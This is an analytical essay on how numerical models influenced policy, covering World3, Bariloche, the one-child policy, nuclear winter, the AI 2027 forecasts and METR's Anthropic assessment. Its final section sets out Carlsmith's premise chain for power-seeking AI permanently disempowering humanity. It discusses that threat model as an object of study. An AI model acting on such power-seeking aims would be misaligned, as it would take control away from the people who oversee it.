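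Accounts of Global 2000's influence conflict. The Environment & Society Portal states that no follow-up action was taken after Carter's defeat. In *Half-Truths and Consequences* (1985), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Stephen Moore complained that the report continued to influence policy even though its findings had been "refuted." Lerner and colleagues support a position between these. Speth founded the World Resources Institute, which promoted the report's concerns in Congress and in international negotiations. Frandsen recalled that Representative Howard Wolpe drew on the report when he created the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. A 1983 resolution asking the government to follow the report's recommendations did not pass.

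These findings rest mainly on eight interviews, most of them with people from the environmental movement. The eight included Speth and another former president of his institute, who both had an interest in its success. Three former officials declined to take part. The most specific claim, the link to the 1990 law, depends on one participant's memory.

### The Bariloche model

Latin American researchers built their own model in response to World3. Several of them attended a meeting in Rio de Janeiro where the Club of Rome presented the MIT work, and decided that the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina should develop an alternative. The club helped pay for the feasibility study.

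In *Catastrophe or New Society?*, Herrera, Scolnik and colleagues (1976) attributed the world's main problems to the unequal distribution of power between and within countries rather than to physical causes. They wrote that nearly two-thirds of humanity already lived in poverty, so for most people the catastrophe was already happening. Seefried adds that the group saw zero growth as a way to secure Western dominance and deny poorer countries the chance to develop.

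The Bariloche team wanted to know whether every region of the world could meet its people's basic needs within a reasonable time, starting from what it had. Their model divided the world into the developed countries, Latin America, Africa and Asia. Each region had five economic sectors: food, housing, education, capital goods, and all other goods and services. At each step, the program divided capital and labor among these sectors to maximize life expectancy. World3, by contrast, used fixed rules to estimate how people would spend their output.

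World3 could not address that question, because it used world averages. Suppose each person needs 1.5 units of food, a third of the people have 3 units each, and the rest have 1 each. The average is about 1.7, so a model of averages shows enough food while two-thirds of the people are hungry.

But the Bariloche model could not test World3's conclusion either, because each group had built its own answer to the question that divided them into its model. The Bariloche team argued in a separate analysis that resources and pollution would set no absolute limits in the foreseeable future, and based the mathematical model on that view. The model's production equations also allowed for technical progress and let labor replace capital.

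Herrera and colleagues called their model "quite explicitly normative," meaning that it started from a goal. They assumed governments would begin moving toward an equal, essentially socialist society by 1980, and did not try to explain how this would happen. World3's stable run had a similar gap, since it introduced new policies in 1975 without specifying who would adopt them.

Not everyone who rejected physical limits shared the Bariloche group's politics. In Africa, the Club de Dakar, founded in 1974, also rejected physical limits, but it wanted industrial development with private capital, as Melsted, Mody and Roberts describe.

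### Song Jian and the one-child policy

The most serious charge against the Club of Rome concerns China's policy, begun in 1980, of limiting most couples to one child. The writer Matt Ridley holds the club partly responsible for "sparking the horror" of the policy. He relies on the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who studied the policy's origins for some twenty years. Greenhalgh (2003) traced its core ideas to Western science, and in particular to the club's work in the early 1970s.

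The link was Song Jian, a Soviet-trained missile scientist who specialized in control systems. UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes him as a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser. At a 1978 congress on automatic control in Helsinki, Song encountered Western ideas about applying control theory to population. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), Greenhalgh argues that he "boldly and arbitrarily" modified the Club of Rome's work, used it to redefine China's population problem, and persuaded the country's leaders that one child per couple was the only solution.

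Song's projections were much simpler than World3. He took the population by age, assumed a number of children per woman and calculated forward. With three children per woman, China would have more than four billion people by 2080, and with one child, fewer than 400 million. But Chinese women were already having fewer than three children on average, so the four-billion projection assumed a birth rate that China had already fallen below.

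Other scholars of the policy give the projections less weight, mainly because of the timing. A government campaign for later marriage and fewer births had cut the number of children per woman by about half during the 1970s. Officials were already promoting one-child families in 1979, before Song published his projections. China's leaders also wanted to raise income per person quickly, which gave them a separate reason to slow population growth.

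Greenhalgh's account partly supports this view. She writes that the turn to "scientific" decision-making ended a political deadlock and let leaders adopt a strong policy, which suggests that some of them already wanted one. The projections may therefore have mainly affected how strict and universal the rule became. Song gave an exact number of children and claimed that no other number would work. In *Just One Child*, Greenhalgh goes further and describes a few aerospace engineers who "hijacked" population policymaking.

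The link to *The Limits to Growth* is weaker than the link to Song. One of the book's stable runs assumed that couples wanted two children, and nothing in World3 called for a one-child limit, which Song had to add himself. The blog senecaeffect, in *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation*, also found that another writer had taken a sentence about the Helsinki congress almost word for word from Greenhalgh, so several articles that blame the club may all rest on one scholar's research.

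### The Pentagon and nuclear winter

Two opposing sides used the nuclear winter finding to support their policies. Sagan had used it to argue for cutting the world's arsenals by more than 90%. Congress asked the Defense Department for its view, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger replied in March 1985 with a short report. He accepted that a nuclear winter was possible but stressed how uncertain it was, and argued that the risk supported the administration's existing policies. He said a strong deterrent would prevent nuclear war, more accurate weapons with smaller yields would start fewer fires, and the missile defense that Reagan had proposed in 1983 would stop warheads before they reached cities.

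In his words, the issue would "only strengthen the basic imperative of U.S. national security policy," which was to prevent nuclear war. Stephen Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, was dismayed to find the same sentence at the start of the National Academies' 2025 study. He calls it a distraction, since preventing nuclear war was the aim before anyone had thought of nuclear winter. If the policy would be the same whether or not nuclear winter is real, the finding did not influence it.

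Weinberger's argument about warheads has some logic. If the Soviet Union had half of the superpowers' roughly 18,000 strategic warheads and fired them all, a defense that stopped 90% would let 900 through. Cutting the Soviet arsenal by 90% would also leave 900. Someone who counts only the warheads that arrive can use the same figure to support either a missile shield or a treaty.

The two policies differ once smoke is taken into account. An American shield would not stop American warheads, and smoke from burning Soviet cities would spread over the United States too. Even the 900 Soviet warheads that got through would be within the range of 500 to 2,000 that Sagan considered dangerous. Missile defense could prevent a nuclear winter only if it prevented the war, worked almost perfectly on both sides, or led each side not to attack cities.

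The case for accurate weapons was stronger. Since cities produced more than half of the smoke in the TTAPS baseline, a war that spared them would produce much less smoke. But military targets often lie in or near cities, and leaders might be more willing to use weapons that seem safer.

Ross describes the opposite conclusion, which researchers later called "self-assured destruction." It extends Sagan's point that a first strike might ruin the attacker's own climate, which makes the threat of one less believable. Supporters of disarmament took this as a reason to give up nuclear weapons. A defender of the weapons could answer that it strengthens deterrence by making it even more foolish to start a war.

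### Whether it changed arms control

Leaders of both superpowers spoke of nuclear winter as a real danger. In a February 1985 newspaper interview, Reagan recalled a volcanic eruption in the 1800s that had brought snow in July and asked what a full nuclear exchange would do. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had given him and others a strong reason to act.

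The world's nuclear stockpile peaked in 1986, and the two countries agreed the next year to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. This timing is consistent with nuclear winter modeling having helped, but also with other explanations, such as Gorbachev's rise to power in March 1985, the weak Soviet economy, and the fear of blast and radiation that had already led large crowds to protest. Despite his remark, Reagan did not adopt Sagan's conclusions, since he continued to build new weapons and pursue missile defense. Gorbachev's statement is stronger evidence because he said nuclear winter had influenced his own decisions, but he made it long afterward and named no particular decision.

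Historians of the nuclear winter debate doubt that it had much effect in Washington. Lawrence Badash, in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), finds little sign that it changed American policy. In his account, Sagan appealed to the public because the administration was hostile to the strategy the discovery seemed to require. Paul Rubinson describes how Reagan's officials blunted the challenge by presenting their own program as the way to prevent a nuclear winter.

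A different claim is that Soviet intelligence invented the theory. The main evidence is the testimony of Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000. He alleged that the KGB had circulated a false climate study to stop the United States from placing new missiles in Europe, and that the material had influenced *Ambio*, the journal in which Crutzen and Birks published their 1982 estimate. Soviet officials did publicize nuclear winter when it suited them, but that does not show that they invented it.

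The history of the research is strong evidence against the allegation. Crutzen and the TTAPS group each built on earlier Western work, and Livermore's own scientists also found substantial cooling. The Soviet modelers used much the same smoke estimates as the Americans, so the Americans seem to have influenced the Soviet numbers rather than the reverse.

Nuclear winter came up again in diplomacy much later. Ross reports that severe climate effects were an important part of the case for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which most non-nuclear countries supported in 2017. The nuclear winter finding helped to unite those countries, but no nuclear-armed country has joined the treaty.

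### New Zealand's study and official neglect

New Zealand's government commissioned a more practical study, of how the country would cope with a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere. It paid for the work with part of the compensation it had received from France for the sinking of the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior*. The researchers reported in 1987 that even a country far from the likely targets would be in serious trouble, because it would lose its imports of fuel, medicines and spare parts. They could reach this conclusion without knowing how far temperatures would fall. The climate models had helped to prompt the study, but its most useful finding came from looking at trade.

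Larger countries mostly let the subject drop. James Scouras, Lauren Ice and Megan Proper examined why in a 2024 report for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does much of its work for the US military. According to defensehub's *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, they say officials lost interest because the threat of war seemed smaller after 1991, the science had become politicized, and the proposed remedies, such as complete disarmament, seemed impractical.

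They also think uncertainty gave policymakers an excuse to ignore the issue and avoid hard questions about deterrence. Both sides had used the unsettled science against each other, and policy stalled. In their view, even the study that Congress ordered in 2021 reflected the interest of a few members rather than a priority of the whole government.

The second and third reasons suggest that Sagan's strategy had a drawback. He tied the finding to one policy from the start, so officials who rejected the policy had a motive to doubt the finding. But a quieter approach may not have done better. Crutzen and Birks had published their smoke estimate without a campaign, and it drew far less attention.

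### Where the numbers helped and where they misled

Both models clarified matters most for researchers. Robert Solow, an MIT economist who thought *The Limits to Growth* was mostly without substance, told the American Economic Association in December 1973 that he had been "suckered into reading" it. According to eoinaldo's *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, his reading it led to studies that put exhaustible resources into economists' models of growth. The Bariloche model exposed World3's assumption, unnoticed by most readers in rich countries, that a world average was the right thing to study. In the nuclear winter case, the smoke formula gave researchers separate estimates to check and improve.

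Politicians got much less help in comparing options. Mansholt could not use World3 to choose between a tariff and a tax. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency, defended the book by saying that "to attack particular figures is irrelevant," because the questions mattered more. That was a reasonable defense of the subject, but it gave up the main advantage of a numerical model, which is that a wrong figure should change the conclusion. Reagan's answer was no more exact, since it mostly addressed the book's title.

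Song's projections show the opposite problem. China's leaders did use numbers to choose a policy, but an exact calculation of births did not show how families would respond or what enforcement would do to them. The precision of the birth calculation gave the rest of the argument more authority.

Critics of a weak model can also dismiss a risk that does not depend on it. *The Limits to Growth* projected, without using World3, that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 if people kept burning more fossil fuel. The measured figure was about 370, compared with 280 before industrialization. Anyone who rejected the whole book because the world had not run out of gold also rejected that warning. Moore's verdict that Global 2000 had been "refuted" risked the same mistake, since global warming was among the problems that report described. Similarly, the failed forecast about Kuwait's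 oil wells did not show what a hundred burning cities would do.

Nobody can measure how large these effects were, because we can't observe the 1970s without *The Limits to Growth* or the Cold War without TTAPS. Dates can rule out some claims. The US environmental agency was created in 1970, before the book or Global 2000 was published, so neither could have caused it. Comparing countries also helps a little. The book came out in Britain and West Germany in the same year, but the two countries drew different lessons from it, so the model alone cannot explain either response. The best evidence would be records of officials who changed a decision after seeing a model's result and would have decided differently if the number had been different. Mansholt's letter comes close, but he wrote it before he knew whether the numbers were right.

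## The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 a small research group, the AI Futures Project, released *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might overtake people within three years. In the story, a fictional American company builds an AI in March 2027 that programs better than any person. The company uses it to speed up its own research and, within the year, builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human experts. Humanity survives in only one of the story's two endings.

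The group published five research appendices with the story. One contained the timelines model, which simulated when the AI programmer would arrive. This is the part that most resembles World3 or the TTAPS calculation, because it calculates a date from stated assumptions.

The story's date was earlier than the team expected, as Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the text, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the project, considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median, the date he thought equally likely to be too early or too late, had moved to 2028 during the writing. Others on the team had later medians. Alexander suggested treating the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario." The title gives the year without that qualification, and in November 2025 the team added a note to its website to prevent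 misunderstandings.

### From task lengths to a date

The team forecast when a leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler method extended a trend reported by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had timed people on software tasks and given the same tasks to AI models. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take people. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2024.

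The calculation started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025. Eli Lifland chose ten years as the horizon that a superhuman coder would need, and Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. At 2,000 working hours a year, Lifland's threshold is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes and Jurkovic's is about ten. The median estimate for the first doubling was 4.5 months. The forecasters added a few months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, then shortened the total because AI would help build its successors. The program repeated the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each forecaster's ranges, which gave a spread of dates.

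The result depended heavily on whether later doublings would take as long as the first. The team gave a weight of 45% to growth faster than exponential, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. It gave about the same weight to exponential growth and 10% to slower growth. On the faster curve, the doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, about 3.6 months and so on. The time for n doublings is

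4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so all the doublings together, however many there are, take 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. These are the results before any allowance for AI's help with research:

| Doublings | Time horizon | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
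| 10 | 1.5 working months | 45 | 29.3 |
| 16 | 8 working years | 72 | 36.7 |
| 20 | 131 working years | 90 | 39.5 |
| 50 | 140 billion working years | 225 | 44.8 |

The two forecasters' requirements for a superhuman coder differ by a factor of eighty. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, AI reaches Lifland's threshold more than two years after Jurkovic's. The faster curve shortens that gap to less than eight months, so their disagreement has much less effect on the forecast dates.

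### The critique of the curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the model. One of its main points was that the 45 months do not depend on the starting horizon. If AI could handle only 15-nanosecond tasks in 2025, reaching Jurkovic's threshold would take about 46 doublings instead of ten. At 4.5 months each, the extra doublings would add 13 years, but on the faster curve they add only 15 months. When a Reddit user made this change in the team's code, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026.

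The team replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI already is. By that rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years, and AI would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

This is a good answer to the nanosecond example, but the date still depends on two numbers, the 4.5 months and the 10%. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, the limit would be 90 months instead of 45, and if each were 15% shorter, it would be 30. titotal objected that the team had used exactly 10% in every run and given little reason for it. Lifland soon replaced the fixed value with a range.

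The team conceded that its original case for the faster curve was underdeveloped, but said it should have given that curve more weight. It argued that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible, time horizons must at some point grow faster than any exponential. The team also argued that long projects depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that has learned to manage a one-year project may therefore need little additional skill to manage a two-year one.

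The first argument shows that the curve must eventually become vertical, but not when it starts to bend. Growth could stay exponential until shortly before the end, though the team thought this unlikely. The second argument gives a reason for an earlier bend but no rate. Lifland estimated how much harder some doublings are than others, without checking what his answers implied for the curve. His estimates suggested that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and 30% easier between weeks and years. No single percentage fits both ranges, but the team settled on 8% for its next model. By then it also favored a first doubling of at least 5.5 months. At 8%, a first doubling of 5.5 months gives a limit of 69 months.

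### Running the model backward

titotal also ran the calculation backward from 2025. The team had assumed that AI already made research about 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI, and that a superhuman coder would, in Lifland's version, make it 8.5 times as fast. For the period between, the program used a geometric average, so the multiplier halfway was √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. In titotal's backward run, the same rule gave about 0.6 for 2022, as if AI tools had once slowed researchers down.

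The team agreed that this was a bug. Lifland had meant to average only the extra speed, the part above 1. This gives a multiplier of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9, at the halfway point, and the multiplier can never fall below 1. The correction moved the median arrival date back by nine months.

The faster curve had also missed METR's earlier measurements badly. With the bug fixed, it fit them much better, while the exponential curve fit them worse. The team admitted that the good fit was partly luck, since they had not run the model backward before publishing.

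Even a good fit to past data would have been weak evidence for the model's forecast. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The curves fit about equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other only a few months. The AI 2027 team liked this part of the critique, writing that it "would have been very at home on our own blog." World3 has the same problem, because runs that assume different resource stocks match the same history.

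A stricter test is to see which curve best predicts data that was not used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique can raise the growth rate once without making each later doubling faster, so this result is evidence against the old, slower trend but not for the particular curve in *AI 2027*.

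### The write-up and the code

The team preferred a more complex method that it called benchmarks and gaps. This method estimated when AI would reach a top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then how long AI would take to get from there to doing real work at an AI company. The write-up showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the program never used it. Each forecaster had instead entered a personal estimate of the date. The team answered that the write-up had listed these estimates and explained why they differed from the curve, but it accepted that the text was unclear and changed it.

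Another problem was a graph on the website that showed time horizons rising steeply toward 2027. Its caption said that each doubling gets 15% easier, but the timelines model used 10%, and the graph did not come from that model. Alexander and Kokotajlo had cited new AI models that landed near the curve as support for their forecast, though Kokotajlo called it "way too early" to judge. The team later discovered that a coding error had also distorted the curve. It apologized, but pointed out that the real model's central path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 rose more slowly in 2025, so the new results would have seemed to support the forecast even more strongly if compared with that path.

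The team paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The critics' corrections, along with a few of the team's own, moved the median of the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's settings. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The expected wait from publication nearly doubled, from 28 months to 55. Outsiders could find these errors only because the team had published its code. The World3 team did not publish its code until two years after its book.

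titotal drew a broader conclusion, that people should not base decisions on a model that lacks both strong theory and successful tests. titotal offered no alternative date and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The team replied that nobody can avoid guessing. A person who enrolls in law school is betting that AI will not soon make the degree worthless, whether or not they put a number on it. "Extreme uncertainty" could mean an equal chance in each of the next thousand years or a substantial chance in the next five, and the two call for different plans. The team's view was that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone."

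The team is right that a decision still rests on an assumption when no one gives a number. But the model's most important inputs, including the 10% and the two very different thresholds, came from intuition. Putting those intuitions in a model made them consistent with each other and open to correction, but they are still not measurements. The team has since added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment."

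### Later dates, then earlier ones

In December 2025 the team released a successor, the AI Futures Model, which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original had. The team also changed the milestone to the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

Two months later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the story with events. They estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, so that a year of real time covered about eight months of the story. The results varied widely:

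- The story had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
- METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central path to the story's date, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph.
- The speedup that AI gave to software research was well behind. One critic, using the team's own estimates, put it at 17% of what the story had predicted.

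The story's later events depend mainly on that last item, since an AI that doesn't speed up research can't cause a rapid takeoff. The single average of 65% did not show this. As more data arrived, the team raised the average to about 75% in July 2026, then gave a range of 70 to 90% in August.

The forecasters also give personal medians, which combine the models with other evidence. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's have moved as follows:

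| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Before the April 2026 update | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. New AI models had continued the fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that judgment alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

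By August the team had become dissatisfied with time horizons. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the authors wrote that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, and that different views about the shape of the curve lead to vastly different predictions. titotal had made much the same objection the year before. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version, the extra speed, or uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20:

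log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. Unlike the 2025 curve, the formula is sensitive to the starting uplift, which nobody knows well. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

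Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that forecasts based on uplift, time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates. This agreement provides limited support because the same forecasters chose the inputs and used the same model for the rest of each forecast. The early nuclear winter studies agreed for a similar reason, since they used the same smoke estimates.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

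The forecasts changed again after METR investigated Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and took no payment.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index of many benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about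 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in the computing power used for training.

Outsiders cannot check much of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could not discuss and acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The National Academies' nuclear winter study also had a classified phase, but in METR's assessment the company being assessed chose what to withhold.

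Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the notice to mean that the undisclosed evidence is stronger than the public evidence. He was surprised mainly that others were surprised, since an Anthropic document from six weeks earlier had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. He may be right about the undisclosed evidence, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment of how strong it is.

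*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version of its report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but few readers would have guessed how close that estimate was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also said the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

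The one-sentence summary in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago." It omits both the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

### Back to 2027

On November 10, five days after METR published, the team announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that it expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The team meant AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone is harder than an Automated Coder, and in August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. The team also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar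 work would arrive before 2028.

They estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives a similar number, 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The same calculation changes METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 into 1.2 to 2.4, and the figure of 1.4 for all developers into 1.3.

Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of a speedup of 1.7 by November 2026 at less than 4%. For the new forecast, they kept the model but discarded every run that did not reach 1.7. The median date in the remaining runs was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

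Keeping only the runs that match new data is a sound way to update a forecast if the model's structure is right. But a result so unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt that structure. If the structure is wrong, the surviving runs may match the data for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, raised other doubts in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). Tadepalli points out that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. In one model, if experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. That would account for about a third of a 1.9-fold acceleration on a logarithmic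 scale, so AI could still account for most of it, but not 80%.

Tadepalli also distrusts the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that even a factor of 7 would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind, and their answers imply a factor of about 1.3. But OpenAI asked them to compare its newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so the figure leaves out whatever help the older model already gave.

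He also objects that even after AI research is automated, progress in other fields may depend on slow work such as collecting data. METR's evidence is only about AI research. The objection weakens the forecast for white-collar work more than the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher.

The return to 2027 is so far only another forecast, made partly by the same people as the original model, whose time-horizon method had a median of August 2027. Nobody has yet built a superhuman AI researcher, and even if one arrives next year, that will do little to vindicate the 2025 equations. The August 2027 date came from a program with errors, and the corrected program gave November 2029. The team no longer favors time horizons as the basis for its forecasts, and the new date depends on a measured speedup that was very unlikely under its model.

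The model's central path matched METR's time horizons well in 2025, but this does not confirm the shape of its curve. Starting from 15 minutes, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives a horizon of 95 minutes after a year, while the model's faster curve gives 115 minutes, and noisy measurements make the two hard to distinguish. A seven-month doubling time gives only 49 minutes, so the match does support the team's decision to trust the recent trend over the longer-term one.

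METR's finding also supports one structural assumption in the 2025 model, that AI would noticeably speed up AI research before it could do the research alone. That was a substantive prediction, and many forecasters, including METR's own staff, had not expected so large an effect by now. The finding does not show that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, or that research speeds up along the path the team programmed into the model.

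The changing dates do not in themselves count against the team. The AI dates have moved in both directions as evidence arrived, while World3's predicted industrial peak has only moved later in successive studies. The new forecast is also easier to test than the collapse predicted by World3, because its date is only a year away. But the milestone depends on what a company would choose if it had to give up either its AI or its researchers. If the best evidence stays private, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the forecast came true.

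### A reader in the White House

*AI 2027* reached a large audience before anyone outside the team had examined its code closely. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists.

The most prominent known reader of AI 2027 in government is the US vice-president, J. D. Vance. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read the paper. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well.

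The interview took place a month before titotal's critique, so Vance had read the version with the uncorrected forecast. As with Mansholt and World3, a senior official took up the subject before critics had checked the numbers. But Mansholt drew up a program in response, while Vance named no decision that the paper had changed. His worry about China would be the same whether a superhuman coder arrived in 2027 or 2029.

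## Probability estimates of AI catastrophe

People in the field often express the danger of AI as a single percentage, nicknamed p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 99.9%, by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, down to less than 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. These figures don't all describe the same event. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, puts the risk at 10 to 20%, but he also told CNN that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess."

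Researchers have tried to do better than that by breaking the question into steps, by polling experts, and by running forecasting tournaments.

### A chain of premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered one kind of disaster, in which AI systems that people can no longer control permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He was working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The last two columns show what happens if every estimate changes by ten percentage points:

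| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten points higher | Ten points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 50% | 30% |
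| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 75% | 55% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, which destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 100% | 85% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** | **1.6%** |

Two careful people could easily differ by ten points on each premise, and differences of that size make the highest product about eight times the lowest. Carlsmith's own high and low values gave results from about 1% to about 40%. He wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. The errors multiply here as they did in the nuclear winter smoke formula, but no one can measure these premises the way a surveyor can measure the fuel in a building.

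The chain does show which disagreements matter. A reader who is certain that such AI is coming can replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the product to 7.9%. If the reader also treats the incentives as certain, the product rises to 9.9%. Rapid AI progress can therefore at most double Carlsmith's estimate by making the first two premises more likely. A much higher estimate requires more pessimism about making AI safe or about society's ability to recover from early failures.

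By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Small changes in the individual probabilities are enough to cause an increase of this size. If each of the first five rises by 15% of its value (from 40% to 46%, for example), the product doubles.

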